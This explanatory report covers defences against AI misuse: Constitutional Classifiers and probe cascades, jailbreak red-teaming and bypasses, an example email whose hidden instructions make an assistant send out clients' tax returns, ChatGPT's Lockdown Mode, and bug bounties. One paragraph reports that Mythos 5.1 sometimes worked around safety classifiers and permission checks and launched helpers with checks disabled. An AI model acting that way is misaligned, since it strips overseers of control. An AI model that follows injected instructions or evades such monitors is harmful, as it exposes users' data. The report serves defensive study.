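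Banned users can return quickly, as Anthropic reports from a case involving biology and not fraud. In May 2026 it closed the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days and later used new identities. The dating-app studio obtained Claude through similar resellers, which rotate accounts for their customers, so closing one of those accounts may achieve very little.

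Scammers can also switch models. OpenAI has found that malicious users increasingly combine several, and one group of hackers asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for different jobs. In response, Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their reviews. Sharing findings is the right response to a network that depends on hosted services, but no company can close the account of someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

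Bans are still worth making because they slow scammers down, interrupt conversations with victims and take away a tool the scammers evidently found useful. Outsiders can't judge how well bans work without knowing how many of the same operators were active again a month later.

### Operators who may be captives

The person typing the scam may also be a victim. Criminal groups lure workers with promises of good jobs, take their identity documents and force them to commit fraud under threat of violence, according to the IRS. Some of the Poipet conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and the question of whether trafficked workers could face criminal charges. The network also used ChatGPT to make the kind of job advertisements that draw people into these operations. The advertisements were aimed at people in India, according to The Record's news article *OpenAI*.

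OpenAI says it can't determine any individual's circumstances, and that effective action has to target the criminal organisations as well as the scams. It shared information with the authorities. This is a reasonable but partial answer, because leaving the accounts open would let the fraud continue without helping anyone held captive.

An account can contain both evidence of a scam and a request for help. If a worker asks ChatGPT how to escape, an automatic ban could remove one of the few places where they can ask. Reviewers could look for signs of captivity before closing an account and pass urgent cases to an anti-trafficking organisation. They would have to be careful about any message to the user, because a supervisor may be reading the screen.

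Another of Schneier's readers hoped that criminal groups would replace their captives with AI and stop kidnapping people. Replacing them is technically plausible, since Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of these scams and found that 87% of the labour consists of systematic conversation that a model could readily take over. The dating-app studio had already automated most of its conversations and recruited gig workers for the rest, and it reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Automation could therefore easily increase the number of victims even if it reduced the number of captives.

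## Constitutional Classifiers: a defence against jailbreaks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check each exchange with a chatbot as it happens and can stop an answer partway through. They are named after the constitution, a set of written rules from which Anthropic makes their training data. Anthropic built them to work in real time because a company can't wait weeks to catch someone who is getting a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon. It can take that long to look for scammers across many accounts, since one translated message does little harm.

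Constitutional classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, consider these jailbreaks the most dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without scientific training needs detailed, correct help with nearly all of them and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Their simplified model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester's results. If the process has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance would probably be higher, because a trick that works on one chemistry question may well work on the next.

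### The 2025 system

The constitution lists both acceptable and forbidden content. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A model without safety training writes questions and answers in every category. Software then translates and rewords them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, while a model generates further attacks. Contractors also supplied harmless questions to reduce false positives.

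Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, a Constitutional Classifier learns its rules during training. Anthropic therefore has to retrain it when the rules change, but can generate the new training examples automatically.

The 2025 system had an input classifier, which read the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which read only the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. The product could therefore show text as the model wrote it. On a sample of prompts from testers trying to break the system, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

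Anthropic's main results come from separate tests, and the prototype that did so well against human testers was not the version with few refusals.

| | Prototype | Updated version | Public demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | 183 active testers, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours |
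| Result | No universal jailbreak | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |
| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not given |
| Extra computation | Not given | 23.7% | Not given |

For the prototype, Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a platform for people who look for security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got answers to ten forbidden questions. A model graded each answer against a checklist of details from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Testers submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged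 an answer.

That is a good result for security, but a chatbot that refuses 44% of its traffic is hardly usable. The updated version was far more practical. The 0.38-point increase in its refusal rate amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. But it covered a narrower subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, its false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, so broadening the rules evidently made mistakes more common.

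In a week-long public demo, participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demo was easier to beat than a real product. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in a live product it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers. However, a determined attacker may have much longer than a week.

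### Reading the answer with the question

Later tests exposed a weakness in judging the prompt and the answer separately. Some attacks hid a harmful request inside harmless material, and others produced answers that looked innocent unless read alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that such disguises can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a graduate-level science test, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This gives some protection, since a would-be weapon maker gets worse answers, but it is not dependable because attackers can look for disguises that weaken the model less.

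Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer as it appears, using the earlier conversation as context.

Researchers compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer by the checklist score. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. These counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 attempts on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. A stronger reason to expect an improvement is that the exchange classifier has information that the output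 classifier lacked.

The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation than the older pair, because it used a larger model to read everything. Anthropic had previously used a smaller model to read answers.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to examine them all closely. In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better, costlier one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p, then

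expected cost = c₁ + p × c₂.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the costly one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

so the cascade costs 43% as much as running the better classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that. Halving the share passed on would save only 0.05, while halving the cost of the first stage would save about 0.17. Anthropic also moved to newer models and improved its software, and the whole system ended up 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier.

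A false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but doesn't lead to a refusal, so Anthropic can set that stage's threshold low. The threshold has to be low because the second stage only checks exchanges that the first one flags. If the first stage caught 98% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 95% of those it received, the system would catch about 93%.

Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on this cascade, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of the five worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

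### Linear probes

The obvious saving was to make the first stage almost free. As a model processes each token, its layers produce activations, long lists of numbers that it uses to work out the next token. A linear probe reuses these numbers to estimate the probability that an exchange is harmful:

p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W holds a learned weight for each of them, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and b, and converts the total into a probability. A total of −3 gives about 5%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%.

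Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to score every token as it arrives. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless sentence, and training shouldn't penalise the probe for scoring that sentence as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. They also weighted each position in training in proportion to eᶻ, where z is its averaged total. A position with a total of −4 then counts about 1/400 as much as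 one with a total of 2, so the harmless opening has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalises the probe's most confident false alarms most heavily.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak testing, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%, nearly as low as against a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

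Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's activations are much harder to manipulate than its final answer. This is plausible, but recorded attacks can't test it properly because nobody had adapted them to beat the probe that reads those activations.

### The finished system and its tests

The finished system runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their totals:

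final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total.

Suppose the probe's total is 2 and the classifier's is −4. The combined total is −0.7, or a probability of about 33%, so a strongly negative total from the classifier can outweigh a positive total from the probe.

The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic. With c₁ close to zero, the compute formula gives 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The finished system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the computation.

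| System | Computation (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Finished system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the finished system, a practice called red-teaming. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but chance could easily explain its lead over the other two newer ones. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, paying more for attacks that worked widely, and giving testers practice questions with their grading checklists. These changes should have made the testers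 more effective, which makes the finished system's low rate more impressive.

Anthropic reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues' general definition requires success on only a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it arguably meets that definition. Six answers are much less useful than eight to someone who needs help with nearly every step of a process, but a vulnerability that yields six is still serious.

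The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without controlling the answers. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38 percentage points from the first paper and calls it an 87% drop. The table gives a fairer comparison, since Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Anthropic accepted a few more refusals than the first cascade produced in exchange for a system that used an eighth as much compute.

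Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 500 refusals were mistakes. Anthropic's summary describes the refused queries as harmless, but the paper's count includes every refused query, and some were presumably harmful.

### What the deployed classifiers cover

Anthropic developed and tested both versions of the classifiers on material about weapons capable of mass harm. Its 2025 deployment plan combined real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that check for jailbreaks afterwards, and exempted some users from the restrictions.

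The coverage grew in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with some attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Users then get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which is better for most of them.

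Anthropic also restricted help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling users. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later apologised, made the restriction visible and warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. A hidden restriction gives attackers less information they could use to evade it, but an honest researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell why or complain about the mistake.

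For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
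| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow, though some mistakes will happen |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a safety margin. It sets the threshold for blocking so low that only requests that look clearly safe get through, and some reasonable requests get blocked.

The classifiers' prohibited category includes phishing that delivers malware, but fraud and scams without malware are outside their scope. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics but doesn't specify which.

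### Bypasses and outside tests in 2026

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes hours of human testing a less useful measure of a defence's strength, because software can keep trying without breaks.

The classifiers still have some use, because automated searching can be very conspicuous. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the 198,000 attempts on the finished system must have produced at least 9,900 refusals. A company that monitors accounts as well as individual exchanges should notice that. Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts over many accounts, as scammers do.

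Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, had a more public test. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The White House's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

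The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers can check the claim by running those models. The company also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

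Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't predict how well it will do against new techniques. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The head of one company told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

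The dispute over whether the bypass was serious led Anthropic to propose a scale for grading jailbreaks, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall grade of zero, whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw would have received a high grade before anyone knew about the flaw, but would get zero today. This rule is sensible for judging risk, but it means a low grade doesn't show that the classifier worked.

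Bypasses can also come from the model itself. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Together with cases in which it started helper programs with permission checks turned off, these made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

### Similar defences at OpenAI and Google

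OpenAI introduced a comparable two-stage filter for biology in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier decides whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines it only if so. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so the first stage should miss little. But it also passes on harmless content, such as students' homework about cells, which makes p larger in the cost formula. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm instead, which is harder but allows it to pass on less.

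Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and uses a larger model only for scores in between. In the paper's tests, the cascade made fewer errors than the larger model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's system uses its second stage to check every request the probe flags, even those with the highest scores. This costs more, but it can clear harmless requests that the probe flagged by mistake.

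Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, partly because averaging token scores can hide a short harmful passage. If ten tokens out of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, about the same as for a harmless text. They addressed this by using the highest scores in the text instead of an average.

They also acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google's probes monitor only the user's input, while Anthropic's system also monitors the answer, so the finding may not apply fully to Anthropic's system. It is still a good reason to doubt that reading a model's activations makes probes hard to fool.

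### Would this work for self-harm and fraud?

The method can be adapted to any topic, as Anthropic (2025) says, in the narrow sense that anyone can write new rules and generate new examples. But it is unusually well suited to weapons, because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, and very few people have a good reason to ask for them.

The boundary between harmful and harmless requests is less clear in biology, where growing a dangerous pathogen may be the first step towards a weapon or a vaccine. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. It then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology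 requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

Anthropic had chosen the broad block so that it could release Fable 5 while still refining the classifier. The improvement two months later suggests that more detailed rules can prevent many false alarms. After the update, Fable 5 still handed over the hardest cases, which were questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same request can come from a drug researcher or an attacker. Anthropic plans to verify researchers and give them separate access for such questions.

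As with weapons, a rule against giving details of self-harm methods can apply equally to a novelist and to someone in crisis. An exchange classifier could enforce it even when a user presents the request as fiction, and might have caught some of the answers that Adam Raine's parents describe. But the classifier would not write a better reply, and an answer that stops mid-sentence is a poor response to someone who may be suicidal, so Anthropic would have to combine the block with supportive text.

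The thresholds used for weapons would be wrong for detecting distress. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic's finished system refuses the same percentage of queries. A classifier that could flag only 0.05% of messages would have to be perfect to find them all. A company can flag many more messages for a helpline banner, since the banner does little harm when it appears by mistake. The cascade may be useful here because a probe could check every message with little compute, and a model that needs more compute could read the longer history before the product alerts a relative.

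Fraud is the worst fit for Constitutional Classifiers. The charity secretary and the scammer would have identical exchanges with the chatbot, so an exchange classifier couldn't distinguish them under any constitution. Handing the request to a weaker model doesn't help either, because older chatbots were already writing usable phishing emails for reporters who offered a mild pretext. A scammer may also need only one answer, unlike a weapon maker, who needs many, so a defence that stops universal jailbreaks but lets a few answers through would still give the scammer what he wants.

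The method could still catch requests that are suspicious in themselves, such as one for a forged passport. Anthropic's solution for biologists is to verify users, but this would be much harder to justify for fraud because it would mean checking the identity of anyone who wants help with a fundraising letter.

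## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: why prompt injection and data theft need other controls

The safeguards described so far mostly control what a chatbot may say. They do little to protect someone whose chatbot can read email, open files and visit websites, because an outsider may be able to use those abilities to harm the user even if no forbidden text appears. That protection comes from the security plane, the controls on which data, tools and network connections a model can reach. These controls include Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI announced in February 2026.

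### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose an accountant has connected an AI assistant to her mailbox and files. An attacker sends her an email that looks like an ordinary message from a supplier but contains hidden instructions for the assistant to send her clients' tax returns to an outside address. When she asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail, it treats the hidden instructions as part of its task and sends the files.

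Planting the instruction is indirect prompt injection, and transferring the files without authorisation is data exfiltration. An injection can also do harm without stealing anything. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples, an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends an attacker a summary of all of someone's email. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that researchers have repeatedly shown that a single hidden instruction can extract data from a linked inbox.

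The accountant's case differs in almost every respect from that of a user who asks for a scam letter.

| | A user asks for a scam letter | An email contains hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | A third party, who may not have an account with the company |
| Who is harmed | The people who receive the letter | The user, and anyone whose data the user holds |
| Where the instruction enters | The user's own message | Material that the assistant reads during an honest task |
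| Whether any text looks harmful | Sometimes, for example if the user admits the fraud | Often not, since people send files to outside addresses every day |

Closing the account after a prompt injection attack would punish the victim. A moderation classifier is little help either, because the same request to send tax returns to an address can be routine or theft, depending on whether it comes from the user's accountant or a stranger.

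The charity secretary and the scammer posed a similar problem, but here the product has information that could resolve it, because it can distinguish the words the accountant typed from those that came from an email. It is hard to make the model act on that difference every time. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) contrasts this with a database, where programmers can keep a command separate from the values it works on. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in an email, but it can't guarantee that it never will.

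### Closing the exits

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, says this kind of theft becomes possible when a system has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data to the attacker. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that the only solution is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the product much less useful. An assistant needs access to private data and to text written by strangers to sort a mailbox, but it can summarise what it reads without sending anything out.

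Lockdown Mode restricts how data can leave ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company first offered it to organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, on 4 June. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what users give up.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
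|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the user's behalf | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't let the code it generates connect to the network |
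| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can work on files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | ChatGPT can't read live data or make changes where this conflicts with the protections; finance and shopping features are unavailable |

Lockdown Mode restricts browsing because loading a web page can also send information out. The browser has to send the site a request for the page, and that request can carry data. If hidden instructions got an assistant to include a client's details in a request to the attacker's website, the attacker could read them in the site's records. Opening a cached page, which is a copy that OpenAI already holds, sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, so the attacker receives nothing. Fetching an image from the web also requires a request, which probably explains the limits on images.

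Lockdown Mode does not stop the injection itself. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behavior and the accuracy of its answers. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT might not be able to read the accountant's mailbox live through her personal account. If she saved the supplier's email and uploaded it, though, the hidden text would still reach the model. It could no longer send her files through the blocked features, but it might make ChatGPT give the wrong bank details in an invoice summary, and she could then pay the attacker herself.

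Lockdown Mode also doesn't change how ChatGPT's memory works. Respan points out that an injection which writes to an assistant's long-term memory can affect every later session that uses it. Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, for example to use agent mode. That chat could presumably draw on private or planted details that ChatGPT remembered from a chat with Lockdown Mode on, so a cautious user should check the memory settings separately.

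### Fixed limits and classifier scores

OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning they apply the same way whatever the text contains. A classifier that looks for injected instructions, by contrast, will miss some. If it catches 99%, an attacker who sends hidden instructions to 100,000 people whose assistants read their mail would still get 1,000 past it. The number could be much higher, because the attacker can practise on their own account and reword the text until it passes.

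An attacker can't get around a disabled feature by rewording the attack. Willison thinks the crucial advantage of Lockdown Mode is that no AI system decides whether to apply the limits, because devious text could cause such a system to lift them.

A fixed limit also blocks harmless activity that a good classifier would allow. Blocking all live browsing is like setting a classifier's threshold at zero. It stops every theft by that route but also every harmless visit to a website, and almost all visits are harmless. OpenAI therefore describes Lockdown Mode as unnecessary for most users and intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

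Whether an individual should turn it on depends on a comparison:

reduction in the chance of theft × loss from a theft > value of the lost features.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the features lost in Lockdown Mode are worth $20 a month to someone, and that the setting lowers the monthly chance of a data theft by 1 in 10,000. The setting is worthwhile only if a theft would cost more than $200,000. A loss that large is unlikely for someone planning a holiday but quite possible for a lawyer working on a merger. The lawyer may also undervalue the protection, since much of the loss would fall on clients, who don't choose the settings.

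Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of theft. The best-known ranking of such risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. Its latest list for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first (OWASP, 2026). OWASP collected 7,714 real incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These incidents made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

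OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because security teams fight injection so hard. This is plausible, and some victims may never learn how their data got out. But there would also be few recorded attacks if practitioners overestimated the danger, so the record can't show which is true. OWASP's advice is sound either way. It recommends that developers assume someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and that they limit in advance what the model may do and where its output can go.

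Fixed limits fail when their designers overlook a way around them. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. OpenAI then patched the flaw. A patch can close such a gap completely, while retraining a classifier usually only makes a known attack less likely to work. OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode has no other gaps, and it lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

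### Apps, workspaces and the default setting

Apps are the largest remaining risk for organisations, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them in managed workspaces. The administrator chooses which apps, and which actions within them, members may use. OpenAI's advice depends on whether an action could send data to someone outside the organisation.

| OpenAI's risk level | Apps and actions |
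|---|---|
| High: not recommended | Any reading or writing through an untrusted app; writing through a trusted app when an attacker might be able to see the result |
| Medium: use with caution | Reading through a trusted app; writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result; searching an index that the administrator manages |

Reading is safer than writing because it doesn't leave a visible change, but it can still supply the private data that an attacker wants. Writing can leak that data even when nobody sends a message. If an assistant adds a client's details to a document that anyone with the link can open, the attacker only has to open the document. An administrator who misjudges who can see a shared folder could therefore undo much of the protection without changing Lockdown Mode.

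Lockdown Mode does not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Developers control Codex's internet access in a separate settings screen, where they can restrict it to approved sites. That screen carries an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI introduced together with Lockdown Mode for network features whose dangers the industry has not yet fully addressed. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards are good enough for general use.

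Willison welcomes Lockdown Mode but argues that if users need a special setting for robust protection, ChatGPT's default settings must not provide it against a determined attacker. OpenAI's default defences include monitoring, measures against data theft through web addresses, and sandboxing, which isolates code from the rest of the system. These presumably stop many attacks, but OpenAI largely concedes Willison's point with its "Elevated Risk" labels.

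An optional setting mostly reaches people who already know about the danger. The accountant has valuable data, but if she has never heard of prompt injection, she has no reason to look for a defence against it. Turning Lockdown Mode on for everyone would remove features that many people use. OpenAI could instead automatically block the ways data can leave a chat, but only in chats that have opened both private files and material from strangers. This would follow directly from the trifecta, though the accountant would lose features in the chats where she uses ChatGPT for work.

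### What the bug bounties pay for

Companies also have to decide which team deals with each kind of failure. Their bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, give some idea of how they divide the work.

Google launched a bug bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search, Gemini or Gmail, and up to $15,000 for reporting one that steals sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses can raise a single reward to $30,000. Google had already paid researchers more than $430,000 for AI-related reports under earlier rules.

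The programme excludes jailbreaks, "prompt injections" and alignment issues, which seems to contradict Google's own example of an injection that steals email. Google probably pays for the effect of an attack rather than the technique. A researcher would earn nothing for just getting a model to follow a stranger's instruction, but would be paid for showing that the instruction could steal email. An earlier version of the rules, Google (2023), treated tampering with a model's training data the same way. It accepted reports only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data.

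Google wants users to report jailbreaks and other content problems through each product's feedback function. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that this function records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is a good reason to use the feedback function, but it doesn't explain why Google shouldn't pay a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak.

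OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. As examples of reports it doesn't want, OpenAI lists a model using rude language or giving information that anyone could find with a search engine.

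Those examples suggest that the companies mainly want to avoid a flood of trivial reports. A bounty can cover jailbreaks if its rules are strict enough, as Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks shows. OpenAI also runs private bounties for certain harms, such as dangerous biology.

The 50% rule also makes reports easier to check, because a reviewer can confirm a qualifying attack in a few tries. But 50% is a high threshold for theft. A criminal who used an attack that works only 5% of the time on 10,000 people could still expect to steal from 500 of them. OpenAI would do well to fix a flaw like that even if it doesn't qualify for a reward.

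| What a researcher finds | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an assistant send out private data | AI bounty | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time |
| Hidden text makes an assistant take a harmful action | AI bounty | Safety Bug Bounty, on the same condition |
| A user gets forbidden content with a jailbreak | Product feedback | Out of scope, apart from occasional private programmes |
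| A user reaches data or features without permission | AI bounty, if an AI system is an essential part of the flaw | Security Bug Bounty |

Google and OpenAI both separate forbidden content from data theft, but they classify data theft by prompt injection differently. Google has merged its rewards for abuse and security reports into one table, and a single panel decides what to pay. OpenAI puts this kind of theft in its safety programme, although it offers Lockdown Mode as a security setting against the same attack. It has a separate security programme for conventional flaws, and the two teams may pass reports to each other. The safety programme also covers ways to evade an account ban, which matter more for stopping scammers than for protecting files.

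### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

People in the field don't agree on the terms either. Willison (2024) complains that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that depends on joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which a website's software mixes a visitor's input into a database command.

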